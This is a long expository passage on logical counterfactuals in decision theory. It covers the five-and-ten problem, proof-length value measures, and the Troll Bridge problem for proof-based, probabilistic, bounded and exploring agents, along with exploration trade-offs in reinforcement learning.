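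Fallenstein explains the failure using models of PA, which are structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in every model, so an agent that looks for a proof that an action yields 10 is in effect checking whether the action yields 10 in every model where the agent takes it.

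In the ordinary numbers the agent takes the safe action, so they don't determine what the risky action would yield. That leaves the unusual models in which the agent takes the risky action. The theorem R → □¬R is true in these models, as every theorem is, so □¬R is true in them too. No actual proof of ¬R exists, but PA treats proofs as numbers, and one of the extra numbers in these models can satisfy the arithmetical definition of "a proof of ¬R" without encoding anything a person could write down.

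The agent therefore takes the risky action only in models that contain a supposed proof that it does not. In these models, the supposed proof triggers the agent's built-in chicken rule, which makes it take the action, and also makes the universe return a utility of 0. The rule was meant to guarantee that the agent would have at least one model in which to examine each action. It does, but the risky action goes badly in every model the rule supplies.

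The agent gets no warning of this. Suppose one action paid off only if PA was consistent and the other only if it was not. PA would then prove nothing useful about either, and the lack of an answer would show that the agent's choice might be poor. But in Fallenstein's problem, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action and refutes neither. She had shown in *Third-person counterfactuals* that an agent in this position chooses optimally when judged by those same provable consequences, so taking 5 when 10 was available counts as optimal by that standard.

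### LaVictoire's repair

A second workshop on 28–30 August 2015 produced a revised conjecture. LaVictoire (2015), in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, credits it to conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. The idea is to assume everything one wants to hold fixed, even if the assumptions contradict each other, and see which conclusions have the shortest proofs.

Let S be a set of axioms, and let d(X) be the length of the shortest proof of X from S, or infinity if there is none. The value of X is

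v(X) = d(¬X) / (d(¬X) + d(X)).

If the shortest proof of X has length 100 and the shortest proof of ¬X has length 900, then v(X) = 0.9. When S is consistent, every sentence it proves has value 1 and every sentence it refutes has value 0. The formula gives no value to a sentence S leaves undecided. An inconsistent S proves every sentence, but some sentences have much shorter proofs than their negations, and v measures this difference.

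In Eisenstat's problem, LaVictoire adds two axioms to PA: "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes the risky action". They contradict each other, since PA proves that the agent takes the risky action only if PA is inconsistent. But a proof that the agent gets 10 takes a few lines, because 10 follows directly from the universe's code and the two axioms. A proof that it gets 0 has to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to reach the inconsistency. So "the agent gets 10" has a value near 1 and "the agent gets 0" a value near 0. LaVictoire says the same reasoning works for Fallenstein's problem.

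The revised conjecture is that the correct counterfactuals are the ones with high values once enough consistency axioms of this kind are added to PA. LaVictoire offered it only for judging an agent from outside and made no claim about how an agent would behave if it used v to decide.

The values behave sensibly in some respects. If the shortest contradiction from S has length N, any sentence follows from S a step later, so v lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). Assuming 1 + 1 = 3 leads to a contradiction almost at once, so v gives no sentence a value very close to 0 or 1. Assuming Fermat's Last Theorem is false allows values much closer to 0 or 1, because the contradiction takes far longer to reach. LaVictoire thinks this may be an advantage, since mathematicians can also say more about the second case. But v cannot account for how early set theorists reasoned quite coherently from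 axioms with a short contradiction that nobody had noticed.

The values are not probabilities, either. The probability of X always equals the probability of "X and Y" plus the probability of "X and not Y", but LaVictoire describes a plausible pattern of proof lengths in which X has a value of about 0.67 while the values of the two parts add up to at least 0.79.

A commenter raised a more practical difficulty. Mathematicians save time by treating important theorems as axioms. If Gödel's theorem is already in S, the proof that the agent gets 0 becomes much shorter, which narrows the gap that the repair relies on. But adding a true, already provable statement to the axioms should not change what would have happened.

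### Why the repair failed

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to the revised conjecture, which LaVictoire acknowledged in a note at the top of his post. The counterexample uses an arithmetical statement X that is very hard to settle, for example that some enormous number is prime. The risky action pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and the safe action pays 5. The agent takes the risky action if it finds a PA proof, shorter than some limit L, that the action pays 10. X is too hard to settle with so short a proof, so the search fails and the agent takes the safe action.

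We add to PA the axiom that everything PA proves is true, along with the false axiom that the agent takes the risky action. Given its code, the agent must then have found a proof that the action yields 10. Everything PA proves is true, so the action does yield 10. This argument is very short, and its length is the same whether X is true or false. A proof that the action yields 0 would have to establish that X is false, which by assumption has no short proof. Such a proof exists because the axioms are inconsistent, but its length should be at least comparable to L. This estimate rests on intuition, since nobody has shown that there is no shortcut.

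The value of "the agent gets 10" is therefore close to 1 even when X is false and the risky action would have yielded 0.

LaVictoire's conjecture adds only the axiom that PA is *consistent*, which is weaker than the axiom that everything PA proves is true. Consistency is enough when X is a statement that a finite calculation can settle, such as the claim that a particular number is prime. Suppose the agent takes the risky action and X is false. PA proves that X is false, because a finite calculation shows it. The agent's search is also a finite calculation, so PA proves that the agent takes the risky action. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 0. But the agent found a PA proof that the payoff is 10, so PA is inconsistent, which contradicts the axiom.

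The reasoning here is too optimistic, whereas in the original counterexample it was too pessimistic. In the original, taking the risky action implied that the agent's logic was broken. Here it implies that the agent had found a correct proof, and therefore that X is true. Both arguments infer from the action what must have led the agent to take it.

A simple ban on such inferences would rule out some that seem necessary. One commenter suggested replacing the agent's code, wherever it occurs in the universe program, with the action under consideration, and then running the program. The same commenter saw that this fails when the universe contains a different program whose choice depends on the same mathematical facts. Working out what that program would do seems to require reasoning from the agent's action back to those facts.

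### Counterfactual Induction

Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, returned to proof length in a series called *Counterfactual Induction*, whose technical parts are dated December 2019 (GreaterWrong, 2019). The series adapts the logical inductor, an algorithm that sets probabilities for mathematical statements as prices in a market where programs called traders place bets. Appel wanted an alternative to conditional probability because traders can cheaply manipulate probabilities that are conditional on something the market considers almost impossible. He also thought that people work out what-ifs by imagining a change, such as a shortage of timber in Estonia, and asking what happens to the price of pencils, rather than by dividing one probability by another.

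For a set of assumptions S, Appel starts by comparing the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S together with X to the length of the shortest one from S alone. If adding X makes the proof much shorter, X fits badly with S and should have a low value. The ratio of these lengths can't itself be the value, because when X is unrelated to S, neither X nor ¬X shortens the proof, and both would get a value of 1. Appel therefore uses the ratio, with an adjusted denominator, only as an upper limit. He also requires that the values of X and ¬X add up to 1, that S itself has value 1, that sentences equivalent by simple logic given S have equal values, and that the value of "X or Y" is at most the sum of the values of X and Y. He thought that some assignment of values always meets these conditions, but he had not managed to prove it for the last one.

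As with LaVictoire's v, the results need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every statement that it belongs to a particular group of one, two or three of them has the value ½. These values meet the conditions on how values combine. The four statements about groups of three are worth 2 in total, but under any probability distribution their values would total 3, because each event belongs to three of the four groups. A trader could buy one of each for 2 and be certain to collect 3, so the market has to allow prices that are not probabilities.

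Appel's conditions make the market harder to exploit, but they do not remove Eisenstat's original objection. In the version with a limited search, let S contain only the assumption that the agent takes the risky action, with PA in the background. If "the agent gets 10" is added to S, a contradiction can be proved in about log n steps of length. Without that addition, a contradiction requires a proof that the agent does not take the risky action, and any such proof is at least roughly n long. The upper limit on the value of "the agent gets 10" is therefore close to zero when n is large. Adding PA's consistency to the assumptions restores the right answer, as it did for LaVictoire, but someone has to know to hold that fact fixed.

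## An agent that weighs probabilities

*Troll Bridge* contains a proof that an agent that weighs probabilities stays off the bridge, just as an agent that acts only on proof does, however small it thinks the risk of an explosion is. Staying is harder to justify for the agent that weighs probabilities. The proof-based agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent, and it has no way to treat consistency as merely very likely. An agent that uses probabilities can be nearly sure that PA is consistent, in which case crossing offers a near-certain +10 against a small risk of −10. Crossing is worth that risk as long as the chance of an explosion is below one half.

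### The agent and its troll

The agent assigns a probability P to every sentence of arithmetic, including sentences about its own action and payoff. Every sentence PA proves gets probability one, and every sentence PA refutes gets probability zero. Only a logically omniscient agent, one that knows every consequence of its axioms, could do this for all sentences. Demski starts with such an agent and drops the assumption later.

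Like any follower of EDT, the agent ranks actions by conditional expectation. This is undefined for an action with probability zero, so the agent deals with that case first:

```
A():
   1   if P(cross) = 0:        cross
   2   else if P(stay) = 0:    stay
   3   else:                   take the action with the higher
                               conditional expectation (if tied, stay)
```

Lines 1 and 2 are a chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of line 1. An agent that crossed at line 3, because it judged the odds favorable, would get +10.

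### The proof

Let X again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The first six steps take place inside PA.

1. Suppose □X, that is, PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either line 1 or line 3 made it cross.
3. If it was line 3, then P(cross) is above zero. Here the proof uses respect for logic: PA proves X, so "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10" has probability zero. The conditional expectation of crossing is therefore exactly −10.
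4. PA also proves that staying gives 0. Respect for logic makes the conditional expectation of staying exactly 0, so line 3 would have made the agent stay. It must have been line 1.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, U = −10. So □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The last step uses respect for logic again, this time outside PA. Because PA proves X, the agent gives X probability one, and its actual conditional expectation for crossing is −10.

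Steps 3 and 4 require that the agent's probabilities respect logic and that PA can prove they do. The reasoning in PA must also allow for the possibility that PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would both prove and refute every sentence, but no sentence can have probability one and probability zero at once. Demski requires probability zero for whatever is refutable, and with that choice the proof covers this case too. P(cross) would be zero, line 1 would make the agent cross, and the bridge would blow up, as X requires. If the agent gave every sentence probability one instead, line 1 would not apply, and the agent might cross without setting off the troll.

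The agent reaches line 3, assuming that PA proves only truths and that the agent gives positive probability to everything PA does not refute. The chicken rule then ensures, as in the five-and-ten problem, that PA refutes neither action, so both have positive probability. The agent compares −10 with 0 and stays.

### One chance in a million

Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that PA is inconsistent, and that being blown up costs only 0.000001. Ordinary weighing of risks gives crossing a value of

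0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−0.000001),

which is about 9.99999. On these figures, it would make sense to cross unless one was more than 99.99999% sure that PA was inconsistent. The agent values crossing at −0.000001 and stays.

The reason lies in how its probabilities fit together. The proof shows that the agent crosses only at line 1, where P(cross) is zero. Under the assumption above, P(cross) is zero only if PA refutes crossing. As with the proof-based agent, the chicken rule turns such a refutation into an inconsistency in PA. Conversely, an inconsistent PA refutes crossing, and line 1 makes the agent cross. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, as it did for the agents that act only on proof. Provided that PA can verify the assumption too, the agent's probabilities have to be these:

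| | Agent crosses | Agent stays |
|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | 0 | 0.999999 |
| PA is inconsistent | 0.000001 | 0 |

A conditional expectation for crossing uses only the column in which the agent crosses. All the probability in that column is on PA being inconsistent, so the chance of an explosion given that the agent crosses is 0.000001 divided by 0.000001, which is 1. The agent still believes that PA is almost certainly consistent, but the calculation doesn't use this belief. The ordinary weighing gave a different answer because it used the same odds on PA's consistency for each action, which makes it a counterfactual expectation rather than a conditional one.

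Demski considers this failure much more serious than the proof-based agent's. In the comments, he says he might come to see the proof-based agent's reasoning as sane, since that agent can never take a risk and would cross only if something had gone wrong. But the probabilistic agent is supposed to be able to take calculated risks. It has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish, and even a strong suspicion would not justify certainty.

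### Changing the payoffs or the tie rule

One reader expected an agent to cross if it wanted to reach the far side badly enough and did not much mind being blown up. This ought to be true of an agent that weighs risks. Demski argues that some choice of payoffs should make the risk worth taking, with crossing safely still the best outcome and the explosion still the worst.

No such choice exists for this agent. The value of a safe crossing does not appear in the proof, so raising it from 10 to a billion changes nothing. The size of the loss doesn't matter either, because Step 4 requires only that an agent certain of being blown up would stay, and this is true for any loss, however small. Even if the explosion left the agent with 0, the same proof would show that crossing gives 0, the two actions would tie, and the agent would stay. It would then give up a possible +10 even though crossing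 could not leave it worse off than staying.

That last case depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it crossed when the values were equal, it would cross at line 3 and get +10. For an agent with this rule, Demski changes the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because of a tie, and he notes that the proof then works as before. If there is any real loss, the proof works with the original troll. Once PA proves that crossing gives −0.000001 and staying gives 0, the values are not tied, so step 4 works under either rule.

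Swapping lines 1 and 2 does not help, although a similar change got the proof-based agent across the original bridge. In that problem the troll tested whether PA was inconsistent, and an agent that considered staying before it considered crossing would never cross if its logic was inconsistent. This troll tests whether the agent crossed because P(cross) was zero, and even with the lines swapped, an agent that was certain of being blown up could still cross for that reason alone.

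### An agent that finds only some proofs

No real agent is logically omniscient. One commenter argued that an agent uncertain about logic can cross without a proof if it expects a good enough outcome, for example because a rule of thumb gives crossing a 99% chance of success. Demski replied that such an agent still accepts a proof when it sees one. Once it sees the proof that crossing gives −10, it is no longer uncertain about that outcome. The agent will therefore refuse to cross as long as it respects the proofs it sees and eventually sees this one.

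A second commenter doubted that the proof would exist for such an agent. Step 3 is the inference from "PA proves X" to "the agent expects −10", but a limited agent may not have found PA's proof, and so might cross at line 3 without expecting −10. One could repair the step by reading □X as "the agent's search finds a proof of X". But a limited search finds only finitely many proofs, and Löb's theorem is about systems that contain all of PA's theorems, so the theorem no longer seems to apply.

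Demski agreed that □ must have the second meaning. He answered that a theorem prover with limited resources can still apply a form of Löb's theorem to itself, given some extra assumptions, and referred the commenter to Andrew Critch's work for the details. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch 2019) extends the theorem to proof systems with bounded computational resources. The result first appeared in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

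Write □ₖX for "X has a proof at most k symbols long", and let X(k) be a sentence that mentions the number k. In its simplest form, the bounded theorem is:

*If PA proves that □ₖX(k) → X(k) for every k above some number, then for every large enough k, X(k) has a proof at most k symbols long.*

The conclusion is stronger than "X(k) is provable", because the proof is short enough for a search with limit k to find it.

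Critch's proof relies on four assumptions about the proof system. It must be able to express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and allow abbreviations. It must also be able to verify any proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to the first proof's length. This last assumption is a version of fact (c), □X → □□X, that bounds the proof length.

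*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the theorem for a specific system, PA plus an axiom about the names of two actions. It uses no abbreviations and proves a weaker form of the last assumption, in which the length of the second proof may grow as fast as the 16th power of the first's length. This is enough because the Löbian argument only needs to confirm proofs that are very short compared with k. The proof checker Lean verified the work, and about 96,000 of the proof's 159,000 lines of code deal with this assumption.

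The bridge argument can now be adapted to an agent that examines every proof up to k symbols long. Let X(k) be the statement "if this agent crosses, U = −10".

1. Suppose a proof of X(k) exists within the limit. The agent finds it and sets its conditional expectation for crossing to −10.
2. For large k the agent also finds the easy proof that staying gives 0, so it will not cross at line 3.
3. If it crosses, it does so at line 1, and the bridge blows up. So □ₖX(k) → X(k).
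4. If PA can verify all this for every large k, the bounded theorem supplies a proof of X(k) within the limit. The agent finds that proof and stays.

For this to work, the agent must go through all the proofs up to its limit, since an agent that only sampled them might miss the proof that matters. Its conditional expectations must follow from the proofs it has found, and it must keep P(cross) above zero unless it has found a refutation of crossing.

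The search might also find two conflicting proofs, one that crossing gives −10 and one that it gives +10. Together they refute crossing, but the combined proof could be slightly longer than k, so the agent would miss it and line 1 would not apply. PA cannot rule this out for every k, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The agent's code therefore has to specify what happens in such a case, and the argument works only if the code either accepts the −10 or sets P(cross) to zero.

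Limiting the search does not make it easier to prove the bridge safe. Such a proof would have to show that line 1 did not make the agent cross, and therefore that the agent's search for a refutation of crossing had failed. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving the failure of a search can take more symbols than the search allows. Their example is a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so it too follows a chicken rule. Any proof it found would be of a false statement, so it finds none and defects. "This program defects" is then true but has no proof within k symbols. The argument that the bridge will blow up avoids this difficulty because it only involves what happens when a search succeeds.

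Nobody seems to have written out the bounded version of Troll Bridge in full. Demski claims that the proof carries over but does not give the details. Critch applies the bounded theorem to programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, as do Duclaux and colleagues. It is also unclear how much searching an agent must do before it finds the proof that stops it from crossing. Levine lists as an open problem how long the proof supplied by the bounded theorem has to be, and asks for an explicit limit above which two FairBots with bounded searches cooperate. An agent whose limit is too low might never find the proof at the bridge. It could then cross by following a rule of thumb and collect +10, while a copy that searched longer would get nothing.

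### With and without the chicken rule

The obvious remedy is to remove the chicken rule, since the troll punishes only crossings that the rule causes. But when P(cross) is zero, the agent cannot calculate an expectation conditional on crossing, so it still needs another way to choose. Suppose it stays in that case, which seems natural for an agent that is certain it will not cross.

A proof that this agent stays would then make P(cross) zero, which would make the agent stay. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that it stays. Like the bold proof-based agent before it had a chicken rule, it would not cross even a perfectly safe bridge. If the code instead began by making the agent cross whenever P(stay) was zero, the same reasoning would prove that it crosses, even if the bridge was sure to collapse.

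Demski calls the situation a catch-22. Without the chicken rule, spurious proofs can determine the agent's action regardless of the payoffs. The rule stops PA from proving which action the agent takes, but it also introduces a bad reason for crossing that a troll can punish. Löb's theorem then lets the agent prove that crossing leads to disaster.

Demski does not think the bridge justifies giving up the rule, because spurious proofs are a much more common danger than trolls. Anyone who drops the rule needs another way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of what would happen if a program did something that it does not do. He also considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning. Replacing the rule with random exploration does not clearly solve the problem, since exploration also makes an agent act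 for reasons other than the merits of the action, and a troll can punish that too.

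## Agents that learn by trying actions

The agents described so far refuse to cross a bridge they have never tried. A natural remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking an action just to learn its result. The agent faces the bridge many times and sometimes crosses at random, whatever it expects to happen. If the bridge holds, the agent should see that its proof misled it.

Random exploration works against a troll that punishes only crossings caused by the chicken rule. A crossing caused by a random draw is then safe, and since PA proves only truths, it cannot prove that crossing is fatal. The Löbian argument fails at the step which assumes that an agent that expects −10 and still crosses must have crossed because of the chicken rule, since the agent might have been exploring. After a few exploratory crossings at +10 each, it would start to cross on purpose.

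But Demski argues in *Troll Bridge* that the only good reason to cross is that "crossing is a good idea", so a troll suited to an exploring agent should also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. The agent then proves again that crossing is fatal, and this time its experience matches the proof.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Demski defends the new troll with a chain of four rules, each a close relative of the one before:

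- (A) If you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
- (B) If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- (C) If you give an action a probability below some small number ε, take it.
- (D) With probability ε, take the action at random.

Rules A and B are identical for an agent that gives probability zero to everything PA refutes and a positive probability to everything else. Rule C treats very unlikely actions like impossible ones. Appel gives a practical reason for this in *Musings on Exploration*. When P(A) is tiny, dividing by it to get a conditional probability magnifies any error in P(B and A). An error of 0.001 shifts the result by 0.002 if P(A) is 0.5, but by 0.5 if P(A) is 0.002.

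Rules C and D both make it hard for the agent to predict its own behaviour. Under C, the agent does something else whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do, so the randomness comes from its own probabilities, whereas under D it comes from outside the agent.

The chicken rule and exploration also have a similar purpose. The chicken rule lets the agent reason about each action, and exploration gives it data for estimating each action's results.

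The two ends of the chain still differ in one important way. If PA is consistent, an agent that follows rule A never has to carry out its threat, but an agent that follows rule D explores regularly and does get blown up.

### The exploring agent's proof

Demski's exploring agent plays the game repeatedly and follows this procedure on each round:

```
A():
   1   with probability ε:       flip a coin; cross on heads, stay on tails
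   2   else if P(cross) = 0:     cross
   3   else if P(stay) = 0:      stay
   4   else:                     take the action with the higher conditional
                                 expectation (if tied, choose at random)
```

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses on an exploration round, or if it crosses and PA is inconsistent. As before, the agent's probabilities respect logic. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses on this round, U = −10". Reasoning in PA:

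1. Suppose □X, and suppose that the agent crosses on this round.
2. Line 4 cannot be what made it cross. The agent would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would have stayed. (If PA is inconsistent, P(cross) is zero and the agent never reaches line 4.)
3. So the agent crossed at line 1 or line 2.
4. If it crossed at line 1, it was exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
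5. If it crossed at line 2, then P(cross) = 0. That means PA is inconsistent, and the troll again blows up the bridge.
6. Either way U = −10. So □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

Step 5 requires that the agent give probability zero only to statements that PA refutes, an assumption Demski's post does not state here. PA proves that the agent crosses if the draw selects exploration and the coin lands heads. No axiom settles the outcome of the draw or the coin flip, so PA can refute crossing only if PA is inconsistent.

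Since PA proves X, the agent expects −10 from crossing and stays whenever it reaches line 4. It crosses only while exploring, and its forecast is right every time. The forecast would be wrong if the agent crossed at line 4 because crossing looked best, since it would then get +10, but the agent never does this.

Exploration cannot reveal this, because the payoff at the bridge depends on the agent's reason for crossing, and exploration produces only exploratory crossings. Demski argues more generally in *Predictable Exploration* that random exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action reliably. He has in mind Newcomb's problem and games between agents, where much depends on what others predict.

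Demski says logical inductors that explore also end up refusing to cross the bridge, though they may cross it safely for a long time before they find the proof.

### A thousand rounds at the bridge

To illustrate the downside of exploring, suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds and explores on 2% of them, flipping a coin each time to decide whether to cross. On average, it explores on 20 rounds and crosses on 10 of those.

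An agent that has found the proof stays put on the other 980 rounds and earns nothing from them. It loses 100 on its 10 exploratory crossings, so its total is about −100. A second agent explores at the same rate but crosses on all 980 of the other rounds. It also loses about 100 to exploration, but it earns 9,800 from its other crossings, for a total of about +9,700.

All ten of the refuser's recorded crossings ended in explosions, as its proof implies. Raising the exploration rate to 20% would lead to about a hundred explosions, a loss of about 1,000 and even more evidence for the agent's belief. The agent that crosses has about 990 crossings on record, with an average payoff of about +9.80, so its data support its policy just as well.

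### A learner that does not reason about itself

The trouble in the example might come from how the troll treats exploration and have little to do with logic. Demski tests this idea on an ordinary reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its estimate of each action's value based on the rewards it receives. It doesn't need a chicken rule, because it never considers proofs about what it will do. But it does need to explore, so a troll can punish it for exploring.

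If the learner starts with a low estimate of the value of crossing, it crosses only when it explores, gets blown up each time and never learns that a deliberate crossing is safe. If its initial estimate is high enough, it crosses from the beginning, gets +10 and keeps crossing.

Suppose that the learner's estimate is a running average in which its initial guess counts as one observation. With an initial guess of −1, it stays, and its first exploratory crossing lowers the estimate to −5.5. With an initial guess of +5, it crosses, and the first safe crossing raises the estimate to 7.5. If its first crossing happens to be exploratory instead, the estimate falls to −2.5 and it stops choosing to cross. But this is not inevitable, and a learner with a high enough initial guess would keep choosing to cross even after this happened.

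This dependence on the starting point fits a theorem by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They study learners whose rewards may depend on both their actions and the probabilities with which they choose them. Suppose a learner comes to rate its actions accurately and to choose those it rates highest. If it settles on a fixed set of probabilities, every action it still takes must be optimal given those probabilities.

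A troll that reacts to the learner's probability of crossing, p, fits this model. Suppose crossing gives an average reward of 20p − 10 and staying gives 0. A learner that never crosses correctly expects that crossing would give −10, and one that always crosses correctly expects +10. The theorem allows both outcomes, so it does not imply that the learner must stay.

Demski concludes that such cases miss the point of Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he proposes two tests for a genuine version of the problem. The first is whether the agent fails by refusing to cross whatever it believed at the start, since staying off the bridge would be reasonable for an agent that thought PA was probably inconsistent. The second is whether there is still a sense in which the agent could have crossed and been fine.

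A stricter troll can make the reinforcement learner fail every time, whatever its starting beliefs. This troll blows up the bridge unless the agent has a record of successful crossings to justify the attempt. It punishes a pessimistic agent for exploring and an optimistic one for its unjustified optimism. No agent can build up the record, because even the first successful crossing requires one. The learner isn't doing anything foolish, though. Demski compares it to someone who stops putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time.

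The tests sort the cases as follows:

| Agent | What the troll punishes | Fails whatever its starting beliefs? | Could simply have crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects proofs | The chicken rule | Yes | Yes |
| Respects proofs and explores | Exploration, or an inconsistent PA | Yes | Yes |
| Learns from rewards only | Exploration | No | Yes |
| Learns from rewards only | Any crossing without a record of success | Yes | No |

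### Is the troll unfair?

Appel thinks Troll Bridge is a poor argument against agents that use conditional expectations and explore, because some version of it would defeat almost any learning agent. The evidence comes from algorithms for multi-armed bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must balance learning about them against earning from them.

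Many of these algorithms sometimes choose at random, and a troll can blow up the bridge whenever they do. A more systematic algorithm that Appel discusses overestimates the value of actions it has not tried and occasionally returns to actions it has rarely taken. If it starts out greatly underestimating the value of crossing, and the troll punishes crossings caused by the exploration mechanism, it learns to stay. Another family of algorithms adds a bonus to each option's expected reward for what the agent would learn by choosing it. The troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing exceeds some threshold. Appel suspects that even people might end up refusing to cross if the troll punished the thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

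The underlying complaint is that the troll punishes experimentation. Randomised trials help people discover causes because the random assignment is related to the outcome only through the treatment, but at the bridge, randomising itself sets off the explosion. Appel argues that if good performance depends on some key assumption, nobody should demand the best result in an environment built to violate it.

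Appel at first made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. A commenter objected that the method is still vulnerable because it randomises which hypothesis the agent acts on. Appel replied that Troll Bridge relies on two separate causes of crossing, the judgement that crossing is best and the exploration step, and that Thompson sampling doesn't separate the two. But Appel then conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite ranking another action higher.

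Suppose an agent assigns 30% probability to "crossing always pays +10" and 70% to "crossing always pays −10". Its expected payoff from crossing is −4, so staying ranks higher. Each round, it still has a 30% chance of drawing the optimistic hypothesis and crossing. When it crosses, the troll blows up the bridge, which rules out the optimistic hypothesis for good. If the agent had started with 60% on that hypothesis, crossing would have had an expected payoff of +2 and ranked above staying. The troll would have let it pass, and the safe crossing would have ruled out the pessimistic hypothesis.

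The revised troll can defeat Thompson sampling, but only if the agent starts pessimistic enough. The same is true of the algorithm that starts by greatly underestimating the value of crossing. These examples fail Demski's first test, and he agrees with Appel that fooling a learner by punishing its exploration is unfair. But the agent that respects proofs and never explores refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and its troll does not spoil any experiments. Appel's argument therefore works as a defence of exploration but does not explain away that agent's refusal.

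### Exploration when mistakes are permanent

Appel also objects to forced exploration for a reason that does not involve trolls. Some actions cannot be undone, and an agent that explores forever will eventually try them. Appel's examples include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. Demski likewise notes that an agent forced to explore would sooner or later press a button that destroys the world. In the invented example above, the agent has a 1% chance of an exploratory crossing on each round. If an explosion destroyed the agent, its chance of lasting 1,000 rounds would be about one in 23,000.

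A more careful way of exploring does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. If no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever, such an agent must keep trying everything, and with probability 1 any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so limited that it could no longer destroy itself.

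The guarantee of optimality is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent's policy only with other policies starting from the agent's current position. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better from there.

Appel and Demski both prefer an agent that explores when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up to get it and does not expect a disaster. This rule would stop the agent from testing the nuclear arsenal, but it would not get a logical agent across the bridge. Once the agent has proved that crossing gives −10, it is certain of the result, so it assigns zero value to the information it would get from trying.

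Such an agent could also hold on to a groundless fear. Appel cites work by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours simple ones. With an unlucky measure of simplicity, AIXI can become convinced that any departure from a particular sequence of actions leads to hell, so it never tries one. Appel suggests that an agent should defer to a human early on when it suspects a trap, and that later it could usually learn about the danger from other evidence, as people can learn about the danger of a full nuclear exchange from smaller tests. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks for the mentor's help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it defers less and less and performs at least as well as the mentor.

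A commenter thought that Appel underestimated traps. Some simple hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then go wrong, so the agent can't foresee the failure from earlier evidence. The commenter also argued that whether a situation contains a trap depends on how we divide our uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. A is the better choice. But if we split the same uncertainty into hypotheses that each fix the outcome in advance, A is a fatal mistake under some of them. No design can avoid every such mistake, so we can only ask the agent to act as well as its current beliefs allow.

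Appel also expected that an agent able to rewrite its own code would remove its exploration step. Another commenter doubted this, because an agent that recognised exploration as useful would keep it. The commenter thought the agent would also keep the chicken rule, since it could see that without the rule it would lose its ability to reason about alternatives. The commenter suggested that an agent might rely on the chicken rule in general but decide, for sensible reasons, not to use it at the troll's bridge. Nobody in the discussion worked out how an agent would decide this.

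### Exploring earlier in the deliberation

The agent could also explore at a different time. A logical inductor revises its probabilities at each step of its computation, so an agent built on one could explore at an early step and decide at a later one. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considers letting an earlier stage of the inductor make decisions. That stage still couldn't predict its own exploration, but other agents that had computed for longer could. But the earlier stage would also be less intelligent.

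In *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018), forum author Nisan discusses a related method called early exploration. He notes that ordinary exploration works poorly when the environment contains a predictor that cannot tell when the agent is exploring. In early exploration, an early stage of the inductor does the exploring.

Nisan later suggested that exploring at every step of the inductor's deliberation might solve Troll Bridge, though he said he had not worked the idea out. If the troll punishes exploration at step n, then exploration at step n − 1 succeeds, and the agent sees a safe crossing. This would block step 4 of the Löbian proof, where every exploratory crossing leads to an explosion. The idea depends on the troll watching only one step. If the troll punished exploration at any step, the agent would again see only explosions when it explored, which would restore the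 inference.

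## Agents that do not fully heed their proofs

The Löbian argument depends on the agent believing whatever it proves. A logical inductor might avoid the argument, because it sets its probabilities through trading and may not fully accept a new proof immediately. Demski nonetheless claims that an agent built on a logical inductor stops crossing once it finds the Löbian proof, no matter how long it has been crossing safely.

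### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced the logical inductor in *Logical Induction* (2016). Its market covers every statement in a formal language such as PA's, including claims about the outputs of very long computations and about the inductor's own probabilities.

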